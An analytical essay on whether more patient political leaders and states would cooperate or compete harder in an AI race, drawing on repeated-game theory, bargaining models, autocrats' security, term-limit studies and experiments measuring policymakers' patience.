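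Over the 18 months between the two completion dates, the averages imply discount rates of 27% a year for politicians and 29% for citizens. The true rates are probably a little lower, because people could switch only at the amounts on the list. They are still much higher than the 5% in the weight formula's examples. At 27% a year, a payoff twenty years away would keep less than 1% of its weight, although people usually discount less steeply over long delays.

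The similarity between the two groups counts against the idea that insecure office makes politicians impatient. Citizens have no seat to lose, yet they discounted the community centre about as steeply as politicians did. Mentioning an election to some of the politicians raised the amount they required by $0.63 million, which would suggest more impatience, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The effect was larger among politicians with safe seats than among those with vulnerable ones, though this difference could also be due to chance.

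This comparison could miss much of the effect of expecting to leave office, because a community centre that opens in two years may still open during a politician's current term. It also excludes people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens. The remaining citizens may have been unusually careful about the choice.

The difference between politicians and citizens was larger in another task from the same project. The task described a government loan programme that had failed to recover all the money it lent. Officials asked for another $100 million, promising that this would make up the shortfall. About 84% of the politicians voted to continue, compared with 71% of the citizens. If politicians are also reluctant to abandon a disappointing AI programme, Drexler's proposal to compete now and cooperate later becomes harder to carry out, because they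 would have to give up a race in which they had already invested heavily.

### Secure and insecure autocrats

Autocrats don't risk losing a fair election, but they can lose power with little warning. The economist Mancur Olson argued that how secure autocrats are in power determines how they treat their subjects' wealth. He compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who controls one territory. The stationary bandit does better by taking only part of what people produce, because they will then keep producing. He may also pay for roads and courts, since a richer population yields more tax. A ruler who expects to be overthrown soon has much the same incentives as the roving bandit.

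Suppose a ruler can seize 100 now and ruin the economy, or collect 20 a year in taxes for as long as the regime lasts. If the ruler doesn't care what happens after losing power, the taxes are worth 20/(1 − d × s), where d is the yearly discount factor and s is the yearly chance of staying in power. With d at 0.95, they are worth 205 to a secure ruler whose s is 0.95, but only 83 to an insecure one whose s is 0.80, who therefore gains more by seizing the 100. Taxing becomes the better choice once s exceeds about 0.84, which means an average of roughly six more years in power.

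Some of the evidence fits Olson's picture of insecurity. Coups account for about a third of all departures from power in autocracies, more than any other cause, according to research cited in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who took power irregularly, for example in a coup, were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. About 80% of the leaders whom domestic opponents forced out irregularly were exiled, jailed or killed within the following year, compared with about 25% of all leaders. An autocrat who fears this has a strong reason to spend money on guards and loyal generals, or to hide it abroad, even if investing it would make the country much richer later.

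Goemans and colleagues also report, from exploratory analysis, that how leaders come to power has a significant effect on economic growth and political reform, and that the effect of taking power irregularly usually fades with time. This is compatible with Olson's argument, because rulers who survive their first years may feel safer and begin to invest. But causation could also run the other way, since a failing economy can provoke a coup and then go on failing under the new ruler. Long tenure is similarly ambiguous, since security might encourage a ruler to invest or result from earlier investments that paid off.

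Olson's argument also depends on investment leaving the ruler's hold on power unchanged. But roads can carry protesters, and independent businesses can fund an opposition. If a project cut the secure ruler's survival rate from 0.95 to 0.90, the value of future taxes would fall from 205 to 138, so the ruler would reject the project unless it brought in at least 67 to offset this loss. A secure autocrat who looks decades ahead and wants AI abundance could therefore still refuse to admit the foreign inspectors a deal required if their presence might weaken the regime.

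## Would more patient rivals cooperate or compete harder?

A leader who looks further ahead gives more weight to AI abundance, but what they should do about it depends on what rivals do. Robert Axelrod's 1984 work on repeated games is the usual source for the view that patience helps cooperation. Two rivals who meet only once in a Prisoner's Dilemma each do better by defecting. If they expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop cooperating, and the threat deters cheating as long as both care enough about later rounds. This effect of expected future dealings on present behaviour is called the shadow of the future.

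In the textbook game described earlier, the payoffs per round are 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and 5 for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation). Cheating therefore gains 2 at once, but if the other side never cooperates again, it loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is worthwhile if all the later rounds together have a weight of at least 1. When each round has a fixed fraction w of the weight of the round before, the later rounds add up to w/(1 − w). For any set of payoffs, the condition for lasting cooperation is:

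w ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment)

With these payoffs, the formula gives the earlier threshold of 0.5. Suppose each round lasts a year and a leader doesn't care what happens after leaving office, so w = d × s. A leader with d = 0.95 and s = 0.80 has a yearly weight of 0.76 and will cooperate. With s = 0.50, the weight is 0.475 and the leader will cheat.

A very small concern for legacy is enough to change the second leader's mind. Cooperation could continue for decades under successors, so even 1% of its value adds up. Raising k from 0 to 0.01 increases the total weight of the later rounds from 0.90 to 1.09, above the threshold of 1. Even a leader with a one in five chance of surviving each year would need a k of only about 0.04.

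This result requires a relationship that never ends, but the AI race may end. If there is a 10% chance each year that one side wins outright and the game stops, the total weight that the leader with k at 0.01 gives to future years falls to 0.80, and cooperation fails. The more secure leader, with a yearly weight of 0.76, would still cooperate, but would stop if that yearly chance rose above about 34%.

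Patience makes cooperation possible in this game without guaranteeing it. If each side expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient it is. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, explain that when players give the future great weight, almost any outcome can be stable. Still, people do seem to respond as Axelrod's argument predicts. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had volunteers play Prisoner's Dilemmas in which chance determined whether another round followed. The prospect of more rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, by close to the amount theory predicts.

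### Holding out for better terms

A real treaty can divide the gains from cooperation in many ways, but the textbook game allows only one way to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must settle on one division before they can enforce it. In his model, two states first bargain over two possible deals, each favouring a different state. Both are worse off without an agreement, and the bargaining lasts until one gives in. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can cheat on the deal.

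Patience helps them to keep the deal. A cheat profits only until the other side notices and responds, so the deal holds if, for each side:

r × Δ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here *r* is the discount rate and *Δ* is the time it takes to detect cheating and respond. Per year, a side gains *z* from the deal, gains *a* from undetected cheating, and loses *c* without cooperation.

Suppose that each year an even deal gives each side 0.5, undetected cheating gives 2 and a breakdown costs 1. A leader who values each year at 0.95 times the year before will keep the deal if the other side can detect and answer cheating within 13.5 years. At a weight of 0.76, the limit is 2.5 years, and at 0.475 it is about 11 months. Unequal deals are harder to sustain. If one side gets only 0.2 a year, the limit for detecting and answering its cheating falls to 1.9 years at a weight of 0.76 and about eight months at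 0.475.

Because the discount rate r is multiplied by the detection time Δ, halving either one helps cooperation equally. Good monitoring can therefore make up for impatient leaders. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections because it expected the United States to use them for spying, and arms talks made little progress. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could easily detect. Reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. AI agreements may need a similar advance in monitoring, since rivals can't easily see one another's progress.

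However, patience also slows bargaining. A state that values future years highly gains more from better terms and loses less by waiting another year for them. In Fearon's model, halving the discount rate doubles the average length of a standoff. Very impatient leaders don't bargain seriously, because neither side would keep any deal they signed. Moderately patient leaders can reach a workable deal quickly. Very patient leaders can also keep a deal, but they may take years to agree on it.

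Judging by Drexler's numbers, abundance could greatly shorten the standoff. The table applies Fearon's model to a case where the two possible deals give one side 60% of the total and the other 40%, and both sides have logarithmic utility. It shows the average wait if neither side gives in at once.

| Total resources under a deal | Both leaders have a yearly weight of 0.76 | Both leaders have a yearly weight of 0.95 |
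|---|---|---|
| Up by 50% | 4.1 years | 21.7 years |
| Up 1,000-fold | 6 weeks | 7 months |

The better terms are worth 0.41 more than the worse ones in both rows. But with a 1,000-fold rise, even the worse terms are worth 6.68, so both sides lose a lot each month without a deal compared with the 0.41 they are fighting over.

In the table, the new wealth begins to flow as soon as the two sides sign. If abundance is instead twenty years away whether they sign now or later, the only drawback of holding out for a year is the expense and danger of racing in the meantime, and patient rivals have little reason to hurry. But in Forethought's example, the surplus from a deal shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. If they hold out for better terms, the side that is ahead might eventually no longer want a deal.

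Fearon says that allowing only two possible deals is probably his most restrictive assumption. In models where the sides can propose any division and know each other's preferences, they typically agree at once, whatever the discount rate. When the sides are unsure of each other's preferences, results differ between models. In some, long delays reappear because holding out is the only convincing way for a side to show that it can tolerate delay.

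Fearon's best historical example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon infers that Dulles accepted the costs of an arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied the same period and concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine. If he is right, there was no deal to hold out for, so patience did not delay an agreement.

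Trade talks are clearer evidence that negotiators try to outwait each other. In the Kennedy Round of world trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

Fearon's cases compare agreements by how long states expect them to last, and don't measure how patient the leaders were. Disputes over borders often last for years, while governments regularly reach short-term agreements on matters such as currency intervention. But a border usually matters more than a single currency intervention, so the larger stakes could explain the longer standoffs. Fearon also doubts that leaders' personal impatience explains much of the difference between states, and points to other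 causes, including unstable governments and elections.

### When winning now brings strength later

In Fearon's model, patient states want a deal but reach it late. In other models, patience can make rivals prefer to fight. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, modelled a conflict over time and found that rivals can waste more resources when they value the future more. Waste also rises with the potential growth rate of their resources. This is a difficulty for Drexler, who sees a large expansion as a reason to cooperate.

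McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, show how this can happen in a simpler game. Two sides compete over a prize worth 100 in each round, and each spends 30 a round on arms. If they settle, they split the prize and each keeps 20 after paying for arms. If either chooses to fight, the fighting destroys 30 of the prize in that round, and each side has an even chance of winning. The winner takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer pays for arms, while the loser gets nothing.

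By fighting, the two sides lose 30 once but avoid losing 60 in every later round. If p is the chance that each round leads to another, the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). Fighting therefore leaves them better off on average when 60 × p/(1 − p) is more than 30, which happens when p is above one third.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this prediction on 72 students, whose pay depended on their choices. To avoid steering the students, the researchers called settling "split" and fighting "flip" in the instructions.

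| Chance of another round | Average points from settling | Average points from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more often when the game was likely to continue. When the advantage of fighting grew from 15 points to 75, the rate of fighting rose only from 63% to 66%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It seems that many students noticed that fighting was the better choice but didn't respond much to the size of the advantage.

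McBride and Skaperdas's experiment used the same continuation probabilities as Dal Bó's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A higher chance of another round made people more cooperative in his game but more aggressive in theirs. The victim of cheating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can punish the cheat in the next round, but the loser in McBride and Skaperdas's game can never strike back, so fear of later punishment cannot deter an attack.

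The AI race could resemble either game. If rivals can copy each new system within months, a developer that breaks an agreement will soon face a response, so patience should help keep the agreement in place. If one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a single success might leave the other unable to respond. Patient rivals would then want that advantage more, because they place more value on its later benefits.

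Arms costs in the experiment were unusually high, at 60% of the prize. McBride and Skaperdas cite average military spending of about 2.5% of GDP in 2007. If arms cost 2.5% of the prize, p would have to exceed 0.92 for fighting to be more profitable. If the fight also destroyed ten years' worth of the prize, p would have to exceed about 0.998. The argument is therefore a weak explanation for a devastating war, but it could still apply to a bid for a decisive lead in AI if that bid destroyed very little.

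The result also depends on both sides judging the gamble by its average payoff. Under Drexler's logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so neither side would risk it, however patient. Suppose instead that the winner gets 100 in later rounds and the loser keeps something. Under the same utility, each side would prefer an even gamble to a guaranteed 20 only if the loser kept more than 4. Patient rivals therefore have less reason to fight if they expect the winner to leave the loser almost nothing.

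McBride and Skaperdas also think patience can promote peace, because they expect people who value the future more to invest more in the institutions that make arms agreements enforceable. If those institutions reduced the cost of staying armed to zero, fighting would save nothing, so patience would no longer be a reason to fight.

### Declining powers and preventive war

A state that expects to grow weaker has a further reason to fight early. Its rising rival might promise to share fairly in future, but could break that promise once it was strong enough. A war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger is called a preventive war.

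Suppose a declining state could fight now, losing 1.5 but securing, on average, half of a yearly total of 1 from then on. If it keeps the peace, it might get the whole total this year, but only 0.2 a year after that because it would be weaker. For a leader who values each year at 0.95 times the year before, war is worth 8.5 and peace 4.8. If the leader values each year at 0.76 times the year before, war is worth 0.6 and peace 1.6. The more patient leader therefore starts the war. War and peace are worth the same to a leader who values each year at about 0.87 times the year before.

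In 2012, the political scientists Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport used construal level theory to reach different conclusions. They argued that long horizons make bargaining easier and that declining powers fight preventive wars too late. The theory suggests that negotiators who picture a distant agreement may think about its purpose and overlook the details that divide them. A declining power may likewise see a distant threat as too abstract to justify a war, and act only after its rival has grown stronger.

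Their claim about bargaining conflicts with Fearon's, and its psychological basis is weaker because construal level theory has replicated poorly. Late preventive wars may also have a simpler explanation. A leader with a yearly weight of 0.76 would choose peace in the example above and leave a successor to face the stronger rival.

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI is in much the same position as the declining state. It has more reason to stop that rival now if it cares about the next fifty years than if it cares only about the next election.

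### When patience makes no difference

In the earlier example, a state that raced gained a larger share of today's economy but risked losing AI abundance later. Its patience mattered because the gain came before the loss. But a lead in AI might also determine how rivals divide the later wealth, in which case much of the gain would come later too.

As an illustration, suppose a 1,000-fold expansion is certain if nobody races. By racing, one side can raise its share of the future total from 50% to 90%, but it also reduces the chance that the expansion happens. On the logarithmic scale, an equal share is again worth 6.91 and a 90% share 7.50. If racing cuts the chance by x, it pays when:

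weight × (1 − x) × 7.50 > weight × 6.91

Racing is worthwhile as long as it cuts the chance of abundance by less than about 7.8 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether abundance is five years away or fifty, provided the leader gives it some weight, because the time weight appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

The next table compares this with the original example, in which racing brings only a larger share of today's economy, worth 0.18. Racing is worthwhile when the weight on the later payoff is below the value shown.

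| What the racer gains | Racing costs 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share now | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| A larger share of abundance | Always race | Never race | Never race | Never race |
| Both | Always race | Always race | 0.34 | 0.11 |

When racing brings both gains, even a leader who gave the future full weight would race unless the damage exceeded about 10.3 points, so patience makes no difference below that level. The disagreement would then be about how dangerous racing is, and persuading leaders to look further ahead would not settle it.

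The 7.8-point limit also depends on how much the racer values extra wealth and how likely it is to win. The limit would be 44 points for a leader who valued every unit of wealth equally. It falls to about 5 points with logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning, if failure would leave the racer with a 10% share.

Avoiding falling behind a rival can justify much more risk than trying to get ahead of one. If the rival is already racing and would otherwise take 90%, the side that holds back gets 10%, worth 5.30. If it races too, it gets half, worth 6.91. Joining the race is therefore worthwhile if the second racer reduces the remaining chance of abundance by less than about 23%. If each racer cuts the chance by between 7.8% and 23%, both sides prefer to hold back as long as the other does, but each will race if it expects the other to. They need a way to reassure each other that they will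 hold back, and longer horizons alone won't provide it.

In a formal model published in 2020 by the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors, developers advance in rounds and earn money from intermediate products, and the first to reach the final stage wins a large prize. They can take safety precautions, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

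Suppose the prize is far larger than the intermediate earnings, and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Carelessness then spreads among competing developers if the risk of disaster is below about 78%, but they would all do better if everyone were careful whenever the risk is above 33%. Between those two levels, competition leaves everyone worse off.

Both limits partly reflect impatience, because the model scores developers by average payoff per round, which rewards winning the same prize sooner. If developers cared only about the size of the prize and not when it arrived, everyone being careful would be the better outcome whenever there was any risk of disaster. But carelessness would still spread if that risk was below about 67%, because a careless developer would still win the race against a careful one.

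## What does the history of leaders and rival states show?

Edelstein (2017), a political scientist at Georgetown University, tries to explain in *Over the Horizon* why established powers so often help a rival that may later threaten them. The United States, for instance, kept trading with China after 2001 while China's economy grew about ninefold and funded a navy that could challenge America's. Edelstein argues that leaders usually put off dealing with such threats, whereas the theory of preventive war assumes that a declining state sees a threat coming and acts on it.

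Edelstein calls the established power's choice a "now-or-later dilemma". Confronting a rising power requires sacrifices now, and the threat may never appear, because the rival could stop growing or turn out to be friendly. Cooperation brings benefits immediately. The rising power expects to be stronger later, so it does best to avoid provoking anyone in the meantime. Cooperation is therefore easiest when the established power focuses on the short term and the rising power on the long term. It breaks down when the rising power becomes impatient and starts to assert itself.

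Suppose an established power can either confront a rising rival, losing 10 today but removing the danger, or cooperate and gain 5 today. If it cooperates, there is a 50% chance that the rival turns hostile in twenty years and inflicts a loss of 100. For a leader who values each year at 0.95 times the year before, that expected loss of 50 equals a loss of 18 now. Cooperation is then worth −13 and confrontation −10, so the leader confronts the rival. For a leader who values each year at 0.76 times the year before, the future loss equals only 0.2 now, and cooperation is clearly better.

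In Edelstein's history, leaders with short horizons cooperate because the benefits of cooperation come first. In the earlier racing example, the benefits of a lead in AI come first and the loss of AI abundance comes later, so the same impatient leader would race. Edelstein's history can therefore show that leaders neglect distant consequences without showing that impatient AI rivals would cooperate.

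### Edelstein's four cases

Edelstein's first case is Germany after 1871. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, feared that other powers would form a coalition around France, so he tied them into treaties that served their immediate interests. He told France that Germany wanted no more territory and supported French expansion overseas. Edelstein treats this restraint as evidence that Germany had a long time horizon, and the other powers' willingness to take what Bismarck offered as evidence that theirs were short. After Bismarck resigned in 1890, more impetuous leaders made Germany's long-term ambitions look dangerous, and France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of the book, offers France's serious internal problems as another possible reason for its weak response.

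The rise of the United States fits the theory less well. In the late 1890s the country aggressively challenged British interests in the Americas, which should have made Britain think about the long term and resist. Britain gave way instead. Edelstein argues that Germany was a more urgent threat, and that American dominance of the region would keep other European powers out. A sense of shared ethnicity and culture also persuaded the British that American intentions were fairly harmless. These reasons are plausible, but they mean the rising power's impatience did not determine the outcome.

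The evidence about horizons is more direct for Germany in the 1920s. In a summary that Zeringue (2017) published, Edelstein writes that Britain was too absorbed in short-term economic problems to deal with a possible German threat. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would damage his country's long-term goals, so he reassured other governments. They then felt able to ease the pressure that the Treaty of Versailles had put on Germany. Edelstein thinks Stresemann's sincerity matters less than whether the reassurance worked. Most states began to compete with Germany only after Hitler took power.

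In the last case, the start of the Cold War, Edelstein concedes that conflict was extremely likely once only two great powers remained, and he uses leaders' time horizons to explain when it began. The defeat of Germany removed the most urgent threat, so the United States and the Soviet Union could both look further ahead. Events in Germany, Turkey and Iran then led Washington to reassess Soviet intentions, and it turned to containment. But Americans also remembered the failure of appeasement in the 1930s, which could have hardened their policy even if they were looking no further ahead than before.

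A common alternative explanation for inaction is that each established power hopes another will deal with the threat. Edelstein replies that this can explain why a state fails to resist a rising power, but not why it signs treaties with that power or helps it expand. This is a good reply, because a state needs some benefit to actively help a rising power, and in most of these cases the benefit came soon.

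### How would anyone measure a horizon?

The political scientist Albert Wolf, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute, objects that Edelstein never explains how to measure a leader's time horizon. If historians infer a short horizon from a state's cooperation, they cannot then use that horizon to explain the cooperation. Letters and cabinet papers could provide separate evidence, as they may for Stresemann, but a leader who talks about the long term might only be justifying a decision made for other reasons.

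A change in beliefs can also look like a change in horizon. In the example above, the leader with a yearly weight of 0.95 cooperates with the rival when the chance of hostility is below about 42%, but confronts it when the chance is 50%. If the rising power seizes a neighbour's territory and the leader's estimate of that chance rises from 25% to 50%, the leader switches from cooperation to confrontation without becoming more patient. Edelstein would say the established power's horizon had lengthened.

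Edelstein's concept is therefore broader than discounting. In the weight formula, a leader's impatience, job security and concern for legacy need not change when a rival does something alarming. Edelstein describes something closer to attention, since uncertainty lets leaders leave the distant future out of their decisions and an act of aggression forces them to consider it.

Established powers sometimes try to reduce this uncertainty with what Edelstein calls "litmus tests", usually proposals or agreements meant to reveal a rising power's intentions. He acknowledges that these tests are unreliable, since a state that suspects it is being tested will behave well, while one that doesn't realise the test matters may see little reason not to act assertively. The United States interpreted Soviet behaviour as aggression when, by his account, the Soviet Union was seeking security. Tests of whether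 a rival will keep to an AI agreement could mislead in the same way.

In a 2018 interview for Georgetown College's *Summer Reading*, Edelstein admitted that he had no answer to whether time horizons belong to states or to individual leaders. He thought Donald Trump's was very short, but added that the United States would have had a fairly short horizon under any president because it saw threats from China and Russia. In his theory, however, signs of a rival's ambition lengthen an established power's horizon. The two statements are compatible if urgent threats shorten horizons and distant ones lengthen them, but without a measure it is hard to know which kind of threat a government thinks it faces. Edelstein also said of time horizons that he had to "plead guilty to seeing them everywhere" and could tell such a story about any issue, so the theory needs a test that could prove it wrong.

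### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

Time horizons are hard to measure directly, so statistical studies often use a leader's hold on office as a proxy. Theories conflict on whether insecure leaders are more likely to go to war. One is that a leader who is about to lose power anyway has little more to lose from a war and might be saved by a victory. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The other is that secure leaders are more willing to fight because they could survive a defeat.

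Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, tested these ideas on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Crises can also cost leaders their jobs, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, they first used facts such as the leader's age, the type of government and the country's recent conflicts to estimate each leader's yearly risk of losing office and of starting an international crisis. They then examined how each estimated risk affected the other outcome.

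Insecure leaders started fewer crises. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would start one in a given year.

| Type of government | Low risk of losing office | Median risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Democracy | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| In turmoil | 5.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |

Leaders at low risk of losing office were about three times as likely to start a crisis as those at high risk. This counts against "gambling for resurrection", the idea that leaders who are likely to lose office start conflicts to try to keep it. It fits the view that leaders with short horizons avoid confrontations that would harm them now. Leaders do seem to face such harm. Among democratic leaders at peace, the estimated chance of losing office within the year was 9% when conditions were of a kind that rarely leads to a crisis, and 34%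 when they were of a kind that often does.

The explanation that secure leaders can survive a defeat is less convincing. Leaders who won or drew a conflict were much less likely to lose office than leaders at peace, but defeated leaders were about as likely to lose it. If leaders rarely lose office over a defeat, being able to survive one is not much of an advantage. A penalty for defeat may not show up in the data, though, because leaders who expect harsh punishment for losing may avoid risky conflicts.

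The size of the effect is uncertain too. To separate cause from effect, Chiozza and Goemans needed factors that affect a leader's security but don't otherwise affect whether that leader starts a crisis. They chose the leader's age, how long leaders usually last in that country, and the outcomes of conflicts. These choices are debatable. An older leader, for example, may care less about events decades away, whatever the risk of losing office. When Chiozza and Goemans allowed conflict outcomes to affect new crises directly, the estimated effect of insecurity fell by half but remained statistically significant.

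Tenure could also reflect how well rivals know a leader. Game Theory 101's *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure*, a teaching page, notes that opponents have had less time to gather intelligence about new leaders, and that this uncertainty can lead to conflict. If so, new leaders should be involved in more crises. Chiozza and Goemans found that, after accounting for the risk of removal, leaders started more crises the longer they had been in office. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't seem to explain which leaders start crises, but it could still explain why rivals start them against new leaders.

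Other proxies have similar problems. Wolf mentions studies that use a shared border as a proxy, presumably because neighbours expect to deal with each other for a long time. But neighbours also have more to fight over and can reach each other more easily. In Chiozza and Goemans's data, countries with more land borders started more crises.

Type of government is an even less reliable guide to leaders' time horizons. An average democratic leader had a 0.7% chance of starting a crisis in a given year, half that of an autocrat, but the difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for the risk of losing office. Someone who compared only democracies with autocracies might credit democratic values or free debate with an effect that came mostly from leaders' risk of losing office.

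Funding an AI programme also differs from starting an international crisis, which is a rare and visible act that can threaten a leader's position within months. The programme may bring jobs and national pride in that time, so an insecure leader who avoids crises could still join an AI race.

### Leaders who cannot run again

Term limits offer a clearer test, because a constitution fixes the date when a leader must go. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014) combined records of term limits in 177 countries between 1816 and 2001 with data on wars and lesser conflicts between states. As earlier research had found, two democracies were much less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states were. But this difference depended on both leaders being able to seek re-election. Pairs in which at least one democracy had a binding term limit were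 as prone to conflict as pairs that included an autocracy.

*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (2017), a follow-up by the same economists, found that conflict was also more likely in the second term in countries that allow a leader two terms. *War and the Reelection Motive* (Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder, 2013) similarly found that, in 48 democracies with term limits, leaders in their final terms were more likely to start conflicts than those who could run again.

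Presidents in a final term are certain to leave office, and final-term leaders fight more, whereas Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at high risk of removal start fewer crises. The findings differ partly because of what counts as losing office. Chiozza and Goemans did not treat American presidents who reached the end of a second term as having been removed. They measured the danger of being thrown out, which a president can reduce by behaving well. A term limit removes that incentive because nothing the president does can extend the term.

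Secure leaders and final-term leaders may therefore both fight more because neither has much to fear from the public. This explanation depends more on the threat of punishment than on leaders' patience. But a short time horizon could also explain the final-term result, since a leader with few years left has less to gain from later rounds of cooperation, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

The two explanations imply different timing for conflict in a final term. Suppose two presidents are starting four-year terms. Both discount future payoffs by a factor of 0.95 per year and care nothing about what happens after they leave office. One cannot run again, and the other has an even chance of re-election. Both give a payoff three years away a weight of 0.86. The first gives a payoff five years away no weight, while the second gives it 0.39. If short horizons cause conflict, the difference in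 conflict between the two presidents should grow as the term runs out and more payoffs fall beyond it. If the loss of electoral punishment is the cause, conflict could rise from the first day of the final term.

The political scientist Kyle Haynes examined disputes that presidential democracies had started since the Second World War. He found that countries were more likely to resist threats from presidents who could not run again, because they doubted the president's resolve. Some final-term disputes might therefore last longer or become more serious because the other side refuses to back down, even if the president is no more aggressive than before.

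A final term that frees a president to accept an unpopular AI agreement could also free them to take military risks that voters would have punished.

### Measuring patience directly

Researchers can avoid these proxies by measuring how patient policymakers are. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues gave the same tests to 509 students at the University of California San Diego and 92 members of the American policy elite. The second group included former members of Congress, senior trade negotiators, civil servants and business executives. Their average age was 52, and they averaged 21 years of experience in government or business.

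Each person made 20 choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days. Those who chose to wait more often counted as more patient. Everyone also rated how likely they were to join a proposed trade agreement. About half of the students read that an independent body would punish countries that broke the rules, while the others read that the treaty had no formal enforcement.

The elites were clearly more patient than the students. People who value the future may be more likely to choose long careers in government and succeed in them, or people may become more patient with experience. The difference is a reason not to assume that all politicians are unusually short-sighted, although the researchers recruited these volunteers through professional contacts, so they may not be typical.

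Patience nevertheless had no detectable effect on willingness to join the treaty in either group. The most patient students were about 3 percentage points more willing than the least patient, but the margin of error runs from roughly 3 points less willing to 9 points more. Enforcement made students about 5 points more willing, so these results are consistent with patience mattering as much as enforcement. The estimate for the elite group is even less precise because the group was much smaller.

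Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that the description of the treaty may have weakened any effect of patience, because it did not specify how long all of the benefits would take to arrive. Differences in patience give people no reason to disagree about a treaty that brings benefits soon. An agreement to slow AI development would have more obvious immediate drawbacks and more distant benefits, so patience might matter more there.

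Patience did affect how the students wanted to negotiate. The researchers asked them how many countries to invite to the talks, on a four-step scale, explaining that inviting more would cover more of world trade but make bargaining harder. The most patient students chose a number about a third of a step higher than the least patient. The effect was real but very small, with patience accounting for only about 1% of the variation in answers. It fits bargaining models in which patient negotiators accept delay to get a better deal.

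The ability to anticipate other people's choices mattered more. In a separate game, players picked a number from 0 to 100 and won by coming closest to a given multiple of the group's average. To do well, a player had to work out what others would pick, knowing that they were doing the same. The few students who reasoned at least two steps ahead were about 11 percentage points more willing to join the treaty, twice the effect of enforcement. In their comments, they were more likely to mention that joining would encourage other countries to join. Some reluctance to cooperate may therefore come from failing to anticipate how others will respond, which more patience would not fix.

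Like the laboratory experiments described earlier, the money test involves a short delay and people's own money, so it is a poor measure of the time horizons that matter for AI abundance. Many students chose to wait only when the later sum exceeded $110, which implies an annual discount rate of more than 200%. But a senator who chose the same way could still care a great deal about the country in 2050.

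### When one side is more impatient

The comparisons so far look at each leader's patience separately, but the difference in patience between two negotiating states can also determine who gets the better terms. Barkin's *Time horizons and multilateral enforcement in international cooperation* (2004) argues that the less patient state has the advantage when the good is rival, meaning that what one state takes is unavailable to the other, as with fish, and that the more patient state has it when the good is nonrival, as with scientific knowledge, which one state can use without leaving less for others.

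A hypothetical fishery shows how impatience can help a state in bargaining. Two states can fish it out now and take 50 each, or preserve it and share a catch worth 16 a year. The patient state values each year at 0.95 times the year before, so it will preserve the fishery for a share of at least 2.5 a year. For the impatient state, the factor is 0.76, so it needs at least 12. If offered less, it would gain by fishing now, which makes its threat to do so believable. The patient state therefore has to give up at least three-quarters of the catch to preserve the fishery.

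Barkin also distinguishes agreements by whether states can exclude a cheat from the benefits. If they can, they can punish cheating by withholding those benefits, but retaliation in kind does not work when they cannot exclude anyone.

| What the agreement covers | Whose interests it tends to reflect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Nonrival benefits that states can withhold (toll goods) | The more patient state | Stronger |
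| Nonrival benefits that reach everyone (public goods) | The more patient state | Weaker |
| Rival goods open to everyone (common pool resources) | The less patient state | Weaker |

An AI agreement could involve all of these. If states shared safety research only with those that kept the rules, the research would be a toll good, and they could punish cheating by withholding it. Protection from a worldwide AI disaster would be a public good, since a state that resumed dangerous development to punish a cheater would also endanger itself. Advanced chips are a rival good, although states can also withhold them. In a dispute over who gets the chips, a government that wants a lead before its next election might therefore win better terms than one willing to wait for AI abundance.

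## Do investors make companies short-sighted?

Chief executives answer to shareholders rather than voters, and they can lose money or their jobs if shareholders sell and the share price falls. Business leaders have long complained that this pressure causes short-termism, the sacrifice of a company's long-run value for near-term results. If they are right, investors could push an AI firm to chase a near-term position even when its managers would rather wait for AI abundance.

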